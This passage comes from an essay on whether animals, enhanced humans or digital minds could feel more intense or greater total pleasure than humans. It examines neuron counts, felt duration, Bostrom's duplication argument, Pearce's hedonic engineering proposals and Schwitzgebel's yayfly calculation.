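Fischer's claim is about pain, as is most of the evidence in this field, including the lobster, the gamma rhythm and the scales for animals' faces. Schukraft says he focuses on pain because researchers have. A review he quotes found that scientists had done very little work on happiness in animals, because people who study animal welfare have mostly wanted to prevent suffering.

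The evolutionary arguments don't fully apply to pleasure either. An animal that ignores a predator may die within a minute, while one that passes up a meal can usually eat later, so intense pain may have been more useful than intense pleasure. Mating could be an exception, because an insect with only one chance to breed has as much reason to take it as to escape from a spider, and might need an equally strong incentive.

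Most of what we know about animal pleasure comes from studies of mammals, such as Berridge's work on rats tasting sugar. Similar hormones and a similar reward mechanism in the brain also help mammal mothers bond with their young. These findings make it likely that a rat enjoys sugar and that a ewe gets some pleasure from her lamb, but we can't tell from them whether either animal feels as much pleasure as a human would.

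Evidence from insects is more limited. In one experiment Schukraft describes, researchers repeatedly shook fruit flies over several days, in a way the flies couldn't control. Afterwards the flies ate much less of a sweet substance they normally seek out, though their reflexes still worked. Schukraft says they seemed to have lost their taste for sweets. If so, they must have enjoyed sweets before. But they may have only stopped wanting the food, as Berridge's rats did when they lost their dopamine.

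Welfare Footprint's *Frequently asked questions* lists four intensities of animal pleasure, called satisfaction, joy, euphoria and bliss, which observers tell apart mostly by how engaged an animal is with what it is doing. Engagement is a reasonable sign of pleasure in a puppy playing with a ball, but it would have misled anyone watching Berridge and Valenstein's rats, which ate more without seeming to like the food more.

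Rethink Priorities infers pleasure from pain differently, by assuming that an animal's best state is as good as its worst is bad. It uses this assumption to convert its ranges into amounts of pleasure or suffering. Schukraft mentions modest evidence that the assumption isn't true even of humans. The "best" human state in Rethink Priorities' calculations is also only the average welfare of an average person in full health, whose pleasure is presumably less intense than the most a person can feel.

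The team show how much the assumption matters with an example. Suppose human welfare ran from 0 to 100, and a chicken's from −9 to 1. The chicken's range would be a tenth of the human range, as if both scales were balanced around zero, but its best moment would be a hundredth as good as a human's best. A chicken whose welfare ran from −1 to 9 would have an equally large range, but its best moment would be nine times as good as the first chicken's.

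## Does a larger or faster mind feel more?

Suppose an engineer promises Nina ten times as much pleasure from her evening bath. He could make every moment of it ten times as pleasant. He could speed up her mind so that twenty minutes in the water felt like more than three hours. Or he could make nine copies of her and run ten baths. For the total, it makes no difference which he chooses:

total pleasure = intensity × duration × amount of experience

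People who think that large brains feel more may mean that their feelings are more intense or that they have more experience at once. People who think that fast minds feel more usually mean that each minute lasts longer for them. Of these three possibilities, only the first makes pleasure more intense.

### Two brains in the same state

Copying Nina might not add any pleasure. If two brains are in exactly the same state, there might be two experiences, or one experience that both brains produce. In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and defends Duplication.

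Bostrom's argument against Unification is partly ethical. If Unification is true, someone could copy a brain in terrible pain without adding any pain to the world. If the universe is also infinite, which Bostrom thinks quite likely, chance would have produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so nobody could ever cause a new pain or pleasure.

Unification also has a strange non-moral consequence, which matters if the moral awkwardness of a view isn't evidence of how many experiences there are. Whether Nina's brain produces any experience in the bath would depend on whether some other brain, perhaps in another galaxy or millions of years ago, had already been in the same state. Her experience could start at 10:32 and stop at 10:34 because of what had happened in places that can't affect her.

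Unification is the view that two identical brains share a single experience. The only defender Bostrom could find was the philosopher Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps them piece by piece. If you are one of the brains, no single swap moves you to the other end, yet you finish there, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about which brain is you, and that there can be two experiences throughout, whichever one we call yours.

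Bostrom seems to be right about this. If so, copying Nina doubles the amount of pleasure and leaves its intensity alone.

### Splitting a wire

Bostrom then asks when the second experience would begin if we gradually turned one mind into two. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and he imagines such a computer made of copper wire.

1. The computer runs its program, and signals pass along the wires.
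2. We imagine a flat plane running lengthwise through every wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. We replace the imaginary plane with a thin sheet of insulation.
4. We pull the two halves apart.

Imagining a plane changes nothing, and neither does moving two halves that already work separately. So the second experience must begin at step 3, even though no current was crossing the middle of the wire beforehand. Step 3 changes what would happen under different conditions. Before it, current could have flowed around a blockage in one half by passing through the other. Afterwards, each half could carry out a different computation if we gave it different inputs.

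We could also insulate the halves only partly, such as one component at a time. If we double each switch but let the two strands rejoin before the next one, we don't get a second experience, because a single switch is far too simple to have one. As the separate stretches get longer, one eventually becomes complex enough that it would have produced an experience by itself. Part of the experience then exists twice. For example, there might be two experiences of the warmth of the water but only one of the music on the radio.

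The other way is to use insulation that leaks at random. Bostrom explains this case using a computer with unreliable parts, each of which gives the correct output 99 per cent of the time. The chance of a thousand operations without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If such a run does occur, it is unclear whether the computer ran Nina's program or only imitated it by accident. It would have run the program if its parts were perfectly reliable, but not if their outputs were as random as coin tosses. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience suddenly disappears at some exact level of reliability between these extremes. He suggests that the *quantity* of experience falls gradually, so that a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind.

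This wouldn't make Nina's bath any less pleasant. Bostrom considers calling the new quantity "intensity" but thinks the word is misleading, because a less intense pain feels different from a more intense one, while 0.3 of a pain feels exactly like a whole one. It is less pain only in the sense that one person's headache is less pain than two people's.

The idea of 0.85 of a mind is hard to interpret. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time doesn't go bald at any exact moment, but we don't conclude that there is ever 0.85 of a bald man. Bostrom allows that it may be indeterminate whether the computer ran the program, and says that fractions could then be a useful refinement of our idea of a mind. But countless curves fall smoothly from 1 to 0, and his argument doesn't determine whether parts that are 99 per cent reliable give 0.85 of a mind or 0.4. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind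 and Value*, a research agenda from Oxford, still lists as an open question whether pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness in a way that affects how bad they are.

### Counting neurons

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a chicken's about 220 million and a honey bee's roughly a million. Some writers have suggested using these numbers as rough weights when comparing the welfare of different species. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Shriver points out that these writers want a stand-in for something harder to measure, and don't think neurons matter in themselves.

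Neuron counts have some advantages as a stand-in for how much an animal feels. Scientists can estimate them for almost any species, and the resulting ranking roughly matches most people's sense of which animals matter more. Any feeling presumably needs some minimum number of neurons. To be in pain, for example, an animal probably has to represent where it hurts and how badly. And if brain activity produces feelings, more of it plausibly produces more feeling.

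The simplest rule is that intensity is proportional to the number of neurons. A human's greatest pleasure would then be about 390 times as intense as a chicken's and 86,000 times as intense as a bee's. One minute of it would equal six and a half hours of a chicken's greatest pleasure, or about 60 days of a bee's, which is longer than most worker bees live in summer. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, so their greatest pleasure would be about three times as intense.

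Even with weights this small, large numbers of animals can outweigh a few people. Shriver gives the example of choosing whether to raise the welfare of ten humans or 5,000 chickens by two points each. The rule favours the chickens, whose total is 5,000 × 2 ÷ 390, or about 25.6 points, compared with 20 for the humans. Shriver says that it favours the humans, but he leaves out a factor of two and counts only 12.82 points for the chickens.

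Shriver rejects the rule for several reasons. Some studies link a thicker cortex in certain areas with greater sensitivity to pain, but many others link chronic pain with a loss of volume in areas associated with pain. In 2013, Wager and colleagues trained a computer program to tell from a brain scan whether someone was in acute physical pain, and it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. But the program had to use decreases in activity in some areas as well as increases in others. Researchers still can't compare two people's pain by whose pain areas are more active, since people who both rate their pain 8 out of 10 can have very different brain scans.

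He also argues that we shouldn't expect a brain to work by counting neurons. A neuron either fires or doesn't, and how strongly it affects the next one depends on the connection between them. A group of neurons that makes an animal pull its foot away could respond to three active cells or to three thousand. Natural selection would act on whether the foot moved at the right time, not on how many cells it took.

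In one thought experiment, Shriver replaces a direct connection in a small network of neurons with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always sets off the next. The network now has 62.5 per cent more neurons but still turns the same inputs into the same outputs, so it would be odd if it felt 62.5 per cent more.

Shriver admits that real brains tend to get rid of idle neurons, so an animal's extra neurons usually have some function. But that function may have little to do with feeling. Larger bodies, for example, need more neurons just to handle their muscles and senses.

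Extra neurons might add experience without making it more intense. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' summary of the report, one reader imagines two robots in a room. One prefers the dark and runs on 1,000 servers, which all do the same computation and vote on the output. The other prefers the light and runs on one server. The reader would turn off the light, reasoning that it is as if a thousand robots wanted it off.

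On Bostrom's account, the number of experiences depends on how the servers are wired. If each runs the whole mind separately and they compare only their final answers, there are a thousand experiences. If they vote after every small step and all continue from the winning result, the computations may merge too often for there to be more than one experience. Neither arrangement makes the robot enjoy the dark a thousand times as intensely. A large brain could contain extra experiences in this way only if some of its parts were conscious by themselves. According to Shriver, people who raise this possibility generally claim only that even a small chance of it could matter a great deal, not that it is likely.

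### What a doubled brain might feel

Suppose the engineer doubles the number of neurons in Nina's brain. If the new ones only pass signals along, like Shriver's chain, her bath feels the same. If every neuron adds its own share of pleasure, her pleasure is twice as intense. A cautious person might therefore reply to Shriver that doubling the neurons could multiply intensity by anything from one to two.

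We can write this as a rule that intensity is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some power *k* between 0 and 1. Doubling the neurons then multiplies the intensity by 2ᵏ, which is between one and two. It takes more than sixteen doublings to get from a bee's brain to a human's, so the choice of *k* greatly affects how their intensities compare.

| Value of *k* | Effect of doubling the neurons | Human intensity ÷ chicken intensity | Human intensity ÷ bee intensity |
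|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | 390 | 86,000 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | 20 | 290 |
| 0.188 | × 1.14 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| 0 | × 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value of 0.188 comes from another reader of Rethink Priorities' summary, who found that it fitted the welfare ranges in Fischer's book well. The fit isn't independent support for counting neurons, since one of the models behind those ranges used neuron counts. A further comment points out that the comparison includes only a few species, which differ in almost every way at once, so many other traits would probably fit about as well.

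Even the limits of one and two are guesses. The reader who suggested 0.188 has also tried values of *k* up to 2, and at *k* = 2 a doubled brain would feel four times as intensely. If a bigger brain is better at calming itself down, *k* could be below zero. Rethink Priorities concludes that neuron counts should be only one part of a broader estimate. That is reasonable, but without a way to find *k*, it is hard to say how much weight to give them.

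### Flickering lamps

A mind might also get more pleasure out of a bath by getting more felt time out of it. Researchers look for differences in the speed of animals' minds partly by using flickering lights. If a lamp flickers slowly, we see it go on and off. If it flickers faster and faster, it eventually looks steady. The rate at which this happens is the *critical flicker-fusion frequency*. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, gives these values:

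| Animal | Flickers per second at which the light looks steady |
|---|---|
| Human | about 60 |
| Pied flycatcher, a small songbird | 146 |
| Honey bees, dragonflies and flies | 200 to 350 |

If felt time were proportional to these numbers, a flycatcher would experience about 2.4 minutes for each of our minutes, and a bee or a fly between 3.3 and 5.8. These factors are tiny compared with the factor of 86,000 that comes from weighting minds in proportion to their neuron counts, but they would matter a lot if a bee's feelings were close to ours in intensity.

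The ability to see fast flicker may be a very poor measure of felt time, though. People can see faster flicker in a bright lamp than in a dim one, but nobody thinks brighter light makes time feel longer. People in danger often report that time slowed down, so Stetson and colleagues tested whether people could see faster changes during a frightening fall. They expected an improvement and found no evidence of one, so the feeling of slowed time doesn't seem to require faster vision. Faster vision needn't slow felt time either, since fast eyes could send signals to a mind that runs at an ordinary speed.

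### The length of a minute

We need to know what felt duration is before we can decide whether it matters. Mogensen distinguishes felt duration from *judged* duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed. If someone is in pain for six minutes and believes the whole time that the pain lasts five, she is no better off for her mistake. Felt and judged duration can differ in practice. People with depression often feel that time is dragging, but they estimate durations about as well as anyone else.

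It seems obvious that felt duration should matter, because how well someone's life goes is supposed to depend on how it is from her point of view, not on clock time. If so, an hour of agony would count for more than an hour of equally intense delight, because time tends to feel slower when people are in pain and faster when they are happy.

Mogensen focuses on pain but thinks his argument extends to pleasure. He notes that a hummingbird presumably doesn't feel that its life is in slow motion, because its speed is normal to it. He therefore looks for whatever changes in us when time seems to slow down, and asks whether other minds might have more of that all the time. He considers two accounts of what it might be.

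On one view, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to the world around us. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it really took a few seconds. Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain such cases by saying that people in danger think much faster than usual, which makes the world around them seem slow.

Mogensen thinks this may well be true, but he doesn't see why it would make a pain worse. Someone whose mind races during a toothache has the same ache for the same number of seconds. She only has more thoughts during it. Extra thoughts of dread about the dentist might make the ache hurt more, but they would do so by making it more intense, not longer. Similarly, it seems that if Nina had thought twice as many thoughts in the bath, the warm water wouldn't have given her twice the pleasure.

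This account also gives us no way to compare species. We would need to count how many thoughts a human and a bee each have in a minute, but they may share no unit of thought. Mogensen compares this to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

On the second account, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and time feels longer when there are more of them. There is some evidence for frames. In one experiment, people watched a stream of vertical lines that contained small sideways shifts. Two shifts in opposite directions cancelled out if they came close enough together. When researchers showed three, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, even though the second and third were closer together. Vision therefore seems to process information in batches of about 450 milliseconds. That is about two frames a second, but people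 can see a lamp flicker dozens of times a second, so flicker fusion can't be a measure of frames of this kind. Some researchers think there are several layers of frames, some much shorter.

A pain that came in more frames might be worse because a frame of pain is the unit from which longer pains are built. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience seems possible. A minute of pain in such a mind would contain no frames, one frame, or infinitely many, and none of these counts gives a sensible comparison with a minute of ours.

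He tries two other ways to make frames matter. Perhaps a mind with more frames feels peaks that a slower mind would average out. Suppose a pain is at 2 for half a second and at 8 for the next half-second, and a slow mind feels it as a steady 5. If the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity, the average badness over that second is (4 + 64)/2 = 34 for the fast mind and 25 for the slow one. Peaks could also make a pleasure better for the fast mind, if doubling the pleasure's intensity more than doubled its value. But a steady pleasure would be no better for the fast mind, and nobody knows whether slow minds average their feelings in this way.

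Consciousness may also flicker on and off too fast for us to notice, with shorter gaps in a faster mind. If each flash of experience lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, shortening the gaps could multiply the amount of experience by at most 1 + *y*/*x*. With flashes of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 40, the limit is five. A millionfold increase would be possible only if we were conscious for no more than a millionth of our waking lives, which is less than a tenth of a second a day. Even then, objective duration would still be what matters, because the fast mind would be better off only by having more clock time filled with pleasure.

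### Simone at different speeds

The best reply to Mogensen comes from a case he sets out himself. Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. Engineers later use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer, and we assume the simulation is conscious. They run it several times at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but each copy of Simone has the same childhood, love affairs and baths, and none can tell how fast the computer is running.

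All of these lives seem to contain the same amount of pleasure. If they do, we can't measure that amount by clock time. This matters beyond Simone's case because electronic circuits can send signals millions of times as fast as neurons. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have argued that digital minds could therefore fit enormous amounts of well-being into a short time.

Mogensen questions the idea that the lives must be equally good because the copies can't tell them apart. To compare two lives moment by moment, we have to decide which moments to pair up. If we pair them by the clock, the paired moments are very different, since after half an hour the fast copy may be middle-aged and the slow one newly born. If we pair them by how far through her life each copy feels she is, we have already assumed that felt time is what counts.

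Mogensen gives a counterexample to the alternative view that two experiences are equal if there is *any* way of pairing their moments so that the subject can't tell them apart. A mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain, which lasts one second in one case and two seconds in another. If we pair each time *t* in the first case with 2*t* in the second, the mind could never tell the paired moments apart, even though two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

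Another argument is that every run carries out the same computation, and that the standard mathematical model of computation doesn't specify how long each step takes. Mogensen replies that this is a well-known gap in the model. Experience takes place in time, so a theory that leaves time out is probably incomplete. He adds that even if the copies' lives are equally good, felt duration may not be the reason. The reason might instead be some deeper feature that the lives share and that has no essential connection to time.

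These replies weaken the argument from Simone, but the view that clock time counts still has implications that are hard to accept. If Simone lived to 80, a copy that takes 80 years to run through her life would get about 700,000 times as much pleasure as one that takes an hour. An operator could also turn one of her baths into a century of pleasure by slowing the computer down, even though the bath would still seem to her to last twenty minutes.

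Simone's defenders can also answer the case of the mind with almost no memory. That mind goes through twice as much activity when its pain lasts two seconds as when it lasts one, whereas Simone's copies all go through the same activity at different speeds. We could therefore measure the copies' pleasure in *simulated* time, the time shown on the clocks inside the simulation. Each copy then gets twenty minutes of pleasure from her bath, however long the computer takes to simulate it.

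Mogensen admits that the intuition behind the case is hard to give up, and simulated time seems a better measure than clock time for comparing Simone with herself. But simulated time works as a measure only because every copy runs the same brain. A bee and a human don't go through the same activity at different speeds, so we can't use it to work out how many of a bee's seconds are worth one of ours.

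## How high could pleasure go?

A larger or faster mind might get more pleasure in total without having any moment more intense than ours. David Pearce wants the moments to be more intense too, and he thinks they could be much more so. The human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells, but Pearce says there are only 30,000 to 40,000 in the mesolimbic pathway, which he calls the "wellspring of pleasure, motivation and libido". He adds that "clearly this isn't nearly enough".

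Receptors on these few cells also limit how much dopamine they release, and neighbouring neurons inhibit them. The dopamine cells die off during adult life, at a rate Pearce puts at over 10 per cent a decade. At exactly 10 per cent, a woman of 70 would have about 59 per cent of the cells she had at 20.

Pearce proposes to multiply pleasure cells and selectively weaken the feedback. He predicts a "modest initial hundredfold" gain in an organism's capacity for well-being, and later states "orders of magnitude more beautiful" than any we can reach now. He knows that a crude version would go wrong, because uncontrolled growth of pleasure cells would be a tumour and too much dopamine activity contributes to the symptoms of schizophrenia. He would therefore also boost serotonin, first with slow-acting drugs (he says crack cocaine would cause far less trouble if it took ten days to work) and later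 with gene therapy. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he also imagines people growing new brain tissue and reshaping their skulls to make room for it.

Pearce's best evidence that the usual limits on mood can be lifted is an accidental discovery from the early 1950s. Doctors at an American sanatorium gave veterans a new tuberculosis drug, iproniazid, and after a few weeks many of the men became exceptionally happy. Most hadn't been depressed before, and the effect didn't wear off as they got used to the drug. Pearce says that relief at getting well doesn't explain it, though he doesn't say how anyone ruled that out. If he's right, people's usual mood can rise and stay high, but the veterans' best moments may have been no better than their earlier ones.

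Pearce also relies on the rats with electrodes in their brains. In *The Genomic Bodhisattva* (2009), an interview with H+ Magazine, he says that pure pleasure is unique in producing no tolerance. Some of these rats pressed the lever more than 1,000 times an hour, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. But lever-pressing is a sign of "wanting", so it shows only that the wanting didn't wear off.

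### A hundred times as many cells

Pearce's count looks low for a human. *Diversity matters*, a review of dopamine cells and Parkinson's disease, gives 400,000 to 600,000 dopamine neurons for the human midbrain and 20,000 to 30,000 for a rodent's. Pearce's figure is closer to the rodent total, although most of the human cells are outside his pathway, in the neighbouring substantia nigra, and *Molecular determinants of selective dopaminergic vulnerability in Parkinson's disease* reports that counts vary with the statistical method.

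The number of dopamine cells matters less than what they do. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still "like" sugar, and studies in humans have had similar results. *Sorting out dopamine's role in reward*, an article on the website Neuroscientifically Challenged, describes a study in which dopamine levels tracked people's craving for amphetamine better than their pleasure in it. In another, people who took a drug that blocks dopamine still felt euphoric on amphetamine. So a hundred times as many dopamine cells might greatly increase craving without adding much pleasure.

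Pearce partly anticipates this. He says that dopamine isn't a magic "pleasure molecule" and singles out certain cells at the front of the nucleus accumbens shell as the critical target, which was a good guess for 1995. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists part of the same region among the known hotspots, along with parts of the ventral pallidum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula. Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026), in *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, report a hotspot at the front of the shell in mice. But feeding is an imperfect guide to pleasure, as Berridge and Valenstein showed in rats.

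The hotspots also lie near areas where opioids have the opposite effect. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, map the effects of tiny opioid injections in the accumbens shell of rats. At the front, the injections increased "liking" reactions to sugar by more than 200 per cent. Further back, the same injections halved those reactions. So an engineer who added opioid receptors everywhere might cancel out much of the benefit.

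To get from there to Pearce's hundredfold gain, one has to accept four things:

1. The engineer has found cells that produce pleasure, and not just wanting.
2. Adding more of these cells strengthens the "liking" reaction.
3. A stronger "liking" reaction produces a stronger conscious feeling.
4. The feeling grows roughly in proportion, without levelling off.

The hotspot experiments support the first fairly well, at least for sweet tastes in rodents. They support the second only indirectly, since the researchers stimulated existing cells. According to the Berridge Lab website, such stimulation can "double or triple" the reactions, which is far less than a hundredfold increase.

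The third is shakier, because "liking" can be unconscious, and Berridge and Kringelbach think the conscious feeling may need additional brain mechanisms. Part of the orbitofrontal cortex seems to track people's reported pleasure better than most other regions, but brain scans alone can't show whether it produces the pleasure or responds to it. If the feeling depends on some later stage, that stage could limit how much enlarging the hotspots increases felt pleasure.

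There is no evidence for the fourth, and it's hard to see how anyone would get it. A rat can stick out its tongue only so many times a minute, so the taste test couldn't register a hundredfold gain. The usual questionnaires for people have an upper limit too. In an interview with Plausible Futures, Pearce says that the first step in measuring happiness is to ask people where they are on a scale from −10 to +10. On that scale, a woman who was at +5 before her gene therapy could report a gain of at most five points.

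Pearce himself gives a reason to doubt that bigger brains feel more. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he criticizes the "dimmer-switch" model, in which awareness gets brighter as animals get more advanced. He says our most intense experiences, such as agony and blind panic, are among the oldest in evolution, while the thoughts we express in language are so faint that we can barely notice them. If so, the extra room in the reshaped skulls might let people think a great deal more without feeling any more joy.

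### Why dinner stops being delicious

None of this shows that the human maximum is the highest possible, and there is a decent evolutionary argument that it isn't. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that our psychology evolved to make us reproduce, not to make us happy. Food stops being delicious once we've had enough, sexual pleasure depends on desire that comes and goes, and boredom dulls nearly every other pleasure. These limits make evolutionary sense, since an ape that stayed satisfied for a month after one good meal would have left few descendants.

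If producing pleasure takes energy, that is another reason for it to fade. Suppose a bird finds between 20 and 23 berries every day. Its brain could produce one unit of pleasure per berry, but the first 20 units would teach the bird nothing, because it finds at least 20 berries whatever it does. Producing no pleasure for 20 berries and three units for 23 would use less energy. A brain that worked this way would soon treat any improvement as normal, which is roughly what people report after a pay rise.

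These arguments give good reason to think that pleasure could last longer and come more often, but weaker reason to think it could be more intense. A flash of ecstasy wouldn't have stopped the ape from doing anything useful if it ended in time for the ape to look for its next meal. And if we multiplied the intensity of all an animal's feelings by the same number, the animal would still make the same choices, as Omar does, so natural selection would favor a smaller number only to save energy.

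Still, if evolution didn't select for intense pleasure itself, it would be an odd coincidence if humans had reached the limit. Evolution didn't select humans mainly for speed either, and a cheetah can run more than twice as fast as the fastest human. But nothing runs a thousand times as fast, because legs have physical limits. The evolutionary argument makes it likely that pleasure can be more intense than ours, but it doesn't establish whether the difference could be a factor of two or a billion.

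### A few moments in a fire

The intensity of pain may suggest how much higher pleasure could go. Shulman and Bostrom observe that an animal can lose its whole reproductive future within moments in a fire, while no meal or mating has as much at stake per second.

As a rough illustration, suppose an animal can expect to have two more offspring, and ten seconds in a fire would prevent both. That is a loss of 0.2 offspring a second. If ten minutes of mating has a one-in-ten chance of producing an offspring, the gain is 0.1/600, or about 0.00017 a second. Per second, the fire changes the animal's expected number of offspring 1,200 times as much as mating does. Shulman and Bostrom argue that, insofar as the intensity of a feeling corresponds to the strength of the behaviour it produces, evolution may have favoured making our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers could then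 design minds whose pleasures were as good as the worst torments are bad.

The worst pains needn't be anywhere near 1,200 times as intense, though. To get an animal out of a fire, pain only has to outweigh whatever else the animal wants at that moment. If the strongest rival motive has an intensity of 10, a pain of 11 is enough. A pain of 20 or 30 might be safer, in case the animal is distracted, but a pain of 12,000 would be far more than necessary.

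Many people find that pain can be more intense than pleasure. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, says that most of us would not accept torture in exchange for any good event of the same length. Pearce shares the intuition but isn't sure of it. In a 2025 interview, Pearce mentions starving rats that won't cross an electrified grid to reach food but will cross it to stimulate their own brains. These rats accept pain for a reward, although again they may want the reward more than they enjoy it.

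If our worst pains are, say, ten times as intense as our best pleasures, then nervous tissue can produce feelings of that intensity. The most believable version of the claim that pleasure could go higher is that it could become as intense as those pains, because people already feel something that strong.

The comparison assumes that pleasure and pain are opposite ends of one scale. In *The asymmetrical contributions of pleasure and pain to animal welfare*, Shriver argues from neuroscience that they are two different types of experience. If he's right, the existence of a terrible pain doesn't show that an equally intense pleasure is possible, just as the existence of a deafening noise doesn't show that there could be an equally strong smell.

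Some views put the ceiling much lower. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions an Epicurean idea that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. On this view, pleasure is relief from some need or irritation, so perfect contentment, at hedonic zero, is the top of the scale. The pleasure of drinking when thirsty fits this view quite well. But a man who is already comfortable may be delighted to hear a blackbird outside his window, and it seems forced to say that the song relieved some need or irritation.

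### Hedons per joule

Carl Shulman compared pleasure and pain in an earlier blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He imagines computer hardware that turns energy into as much pleasure as possible, which he calls *hedonium*, and hardware that does the same for pain, which he calls *dolorium*. He expects hedonium to produce as many units of pleasure per joule as dolorium produces units of pain, because both feelings would need similar links to memory, attention and decisions. The evolutionary pressures that made injuries more painful than sex is pleasurable wouldn't apply, because the feelings wouldn't be guiding an animal's behavior.

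A commenter, Gwern, objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so we might expect painful states to be more common than pleasant ones and easier to produce. Horrific pain is easy to cause by stimulating the right nerves. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to damage because damage is harmful and easy to detect at a particular spot, and that designers needn't copy this arrangement. This seems right for a mind that has no contact with the outside world. Gwern answered that a mind that cares about the outside world and has true information about it can be satisfied only if the world is in a good state, which may take a lot of energy to arrange.

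Knutsson objects, more basically, that without knowing what the units are, we can't begin to say whether a unit of fear or a unit of pride takes more energy to produce. The same is true of pleasure and pain. One could count just noticeable differences, but he suspects that if a machine were built to produce as many of those as possible, some of us would think this was cheating and that the machine wasn't suffering especially badly.

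Knutsson also points out that Shulman's question is about the total pleasure a given amount of energy can produce, not its intensity. With enough energy for 100 units of pleasure, hedonium could produce one experience of 100 units or a hundred experiences of 1 unit each. H could therefore equal D even if no pleasure could be as intense as the worst pain, because a larger number of milder pleasures could make up the difference. Knutsson doesn't dispute that someone could create beings that feel more pleasure and pain than humans do.

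### The top of the dial

A nervous system can carry a limited amount of information. A nerve cell needs about a thousandth of a second to recover after each impulse, so it can't fire much more than a thousand times a second. Its firing is also noisy, so other cells can't tell all of its rates apart. If a pathway can reliably signal 64 levels of pleasure, it carries six bits at a time (2⁶ = 64), and a mind that depended on it couldn't distinguish more than 64 levels.

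This limits how finely intensity can be divided but not how high it can go, since the 64 levels could run from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 10 billion. Finite signalling capacity limits the maximum intensity only if a property of the signal, such as firing rate, determines how strong the feeling is.

Pearce's plan depends on something like that being true, because otherwise more cells and more firing wouldn't help. Suppose the pleasure cells fire ten times a second during a good dinner, and pleasure is proportional to the total number of impulses. Pushing every cell to the limit of a thousand impulses a second would make dinner a hundred times as pleasant. To make it a billion times as pleasant, an engineer would also need ten million times as many cells. Starting from 35,000 cells, that comes to 350 billion, about the number of neurons in four human brains.

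The estimate of four brains' worth of cells, which is large but conceivable if skulls can be reshaped, assumes that intensity is proportional to the number of cells. If intensity rose with the square root of that number, the engineer would need 10¹⁴ times as many cells, or about 40 million brains' worth. Or extra cells might add no intensity and only make the signal more precise. When cells carry the same signal with independent noise, the noise in their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many cells could make the signal ten times as precise. Pearce's hundredfold enlargement might then let people distinguish ten times as many levels of pleasure without raising the highest level.

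His gradients also need room at the top. A cell already firing as fast as it can cannot signal that something even better has happened, so a creature guided by differences in bliss would have to spend most of its time somewhat below its own maximum.

In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom consider another possible ceiling: a feeling might reach maximum intensity once it takes up all of a mind's attention and overrides every other concern. Some people in agony, and perhaps some in ecstatic seizures, may already have reached this point. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a larger and "more conscious" mind could contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience. That may be so, but having more of this experience would not make it more intense.

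A better reply is that a feeling's power to override everything else shows only how it ranks within one mind, as with the octopus and its crab. We should accept the ceiling only if we think intensity just *is* this power. On that view, no pleasure could be even slightly more intense than one that already overrides everything.

### Joy at the flick of a variable

Shulman and Bostrom think designers might find it easier to raise the upper limit of pleasure in digital minds than in ours. Changing a human brain could take surgery or endless adjustments to drugs, and a drastic change might destroy the person it was meant to benefit. A digital mind could have the higher limit from the start. They suggest, more speculatively, that such minds could reach "off the charts" levels of bliss that no human brain can produce.

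They don't say how anyone would tell. If a designer multiplied all of a digital mind's feelings by a thousand, the mind, like Omar, would make the same choices as before, so its choices would be no evidence that the designer had succeeded.

Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker* (2022), which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), extends this idea to insects. A character in the novel has bred *yayflies*, gnats whose brains have extra receptors for pleasure chemicals and extra neurons that produce those chemicals, similar to the changes Pearce wants for humans. The larvae eat kelp. The adults have no mouths, and after laying their eggs they spend their few remaining hours flying in unimaginable joy.

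Schwitzgebel works out how yayflies might compare with people. He supposes that there is one chance in a thousand that they feel anything, and that a yayfly that does feel gets a millionth of the pleasure of an average human life. For the cost of keeping one person alive, somebody could produce 100 million yayflies a day. Over a human life of 100,000 days, the expected pleasure is

0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000 human lifetimes' worth.

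Schwitzgebel gives the answer as a thousand, but his figures multiply to ten thousand. Crediting a yayfly with a millionth of a person's lifetime pleasure is a larger assumption than it sounds. A millionth of 100,000 days is 2.4 hours, and an adult yayfly lives for only a few hours, so the calculation assumes that its joy is about as intense as a person's average pleasure. If its joy were 10,000 times less intense, the yayflies and the person would have equal total pleasure.

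Another character in the novel proposes replacing the insects with a computer model of a yayfly's consciousness and turning up the pleasure "by a trillion trillion trillion trillion". That is a factor of 10⁴⁸, a hundred million times the ratio between the supernova and the glow-worm.

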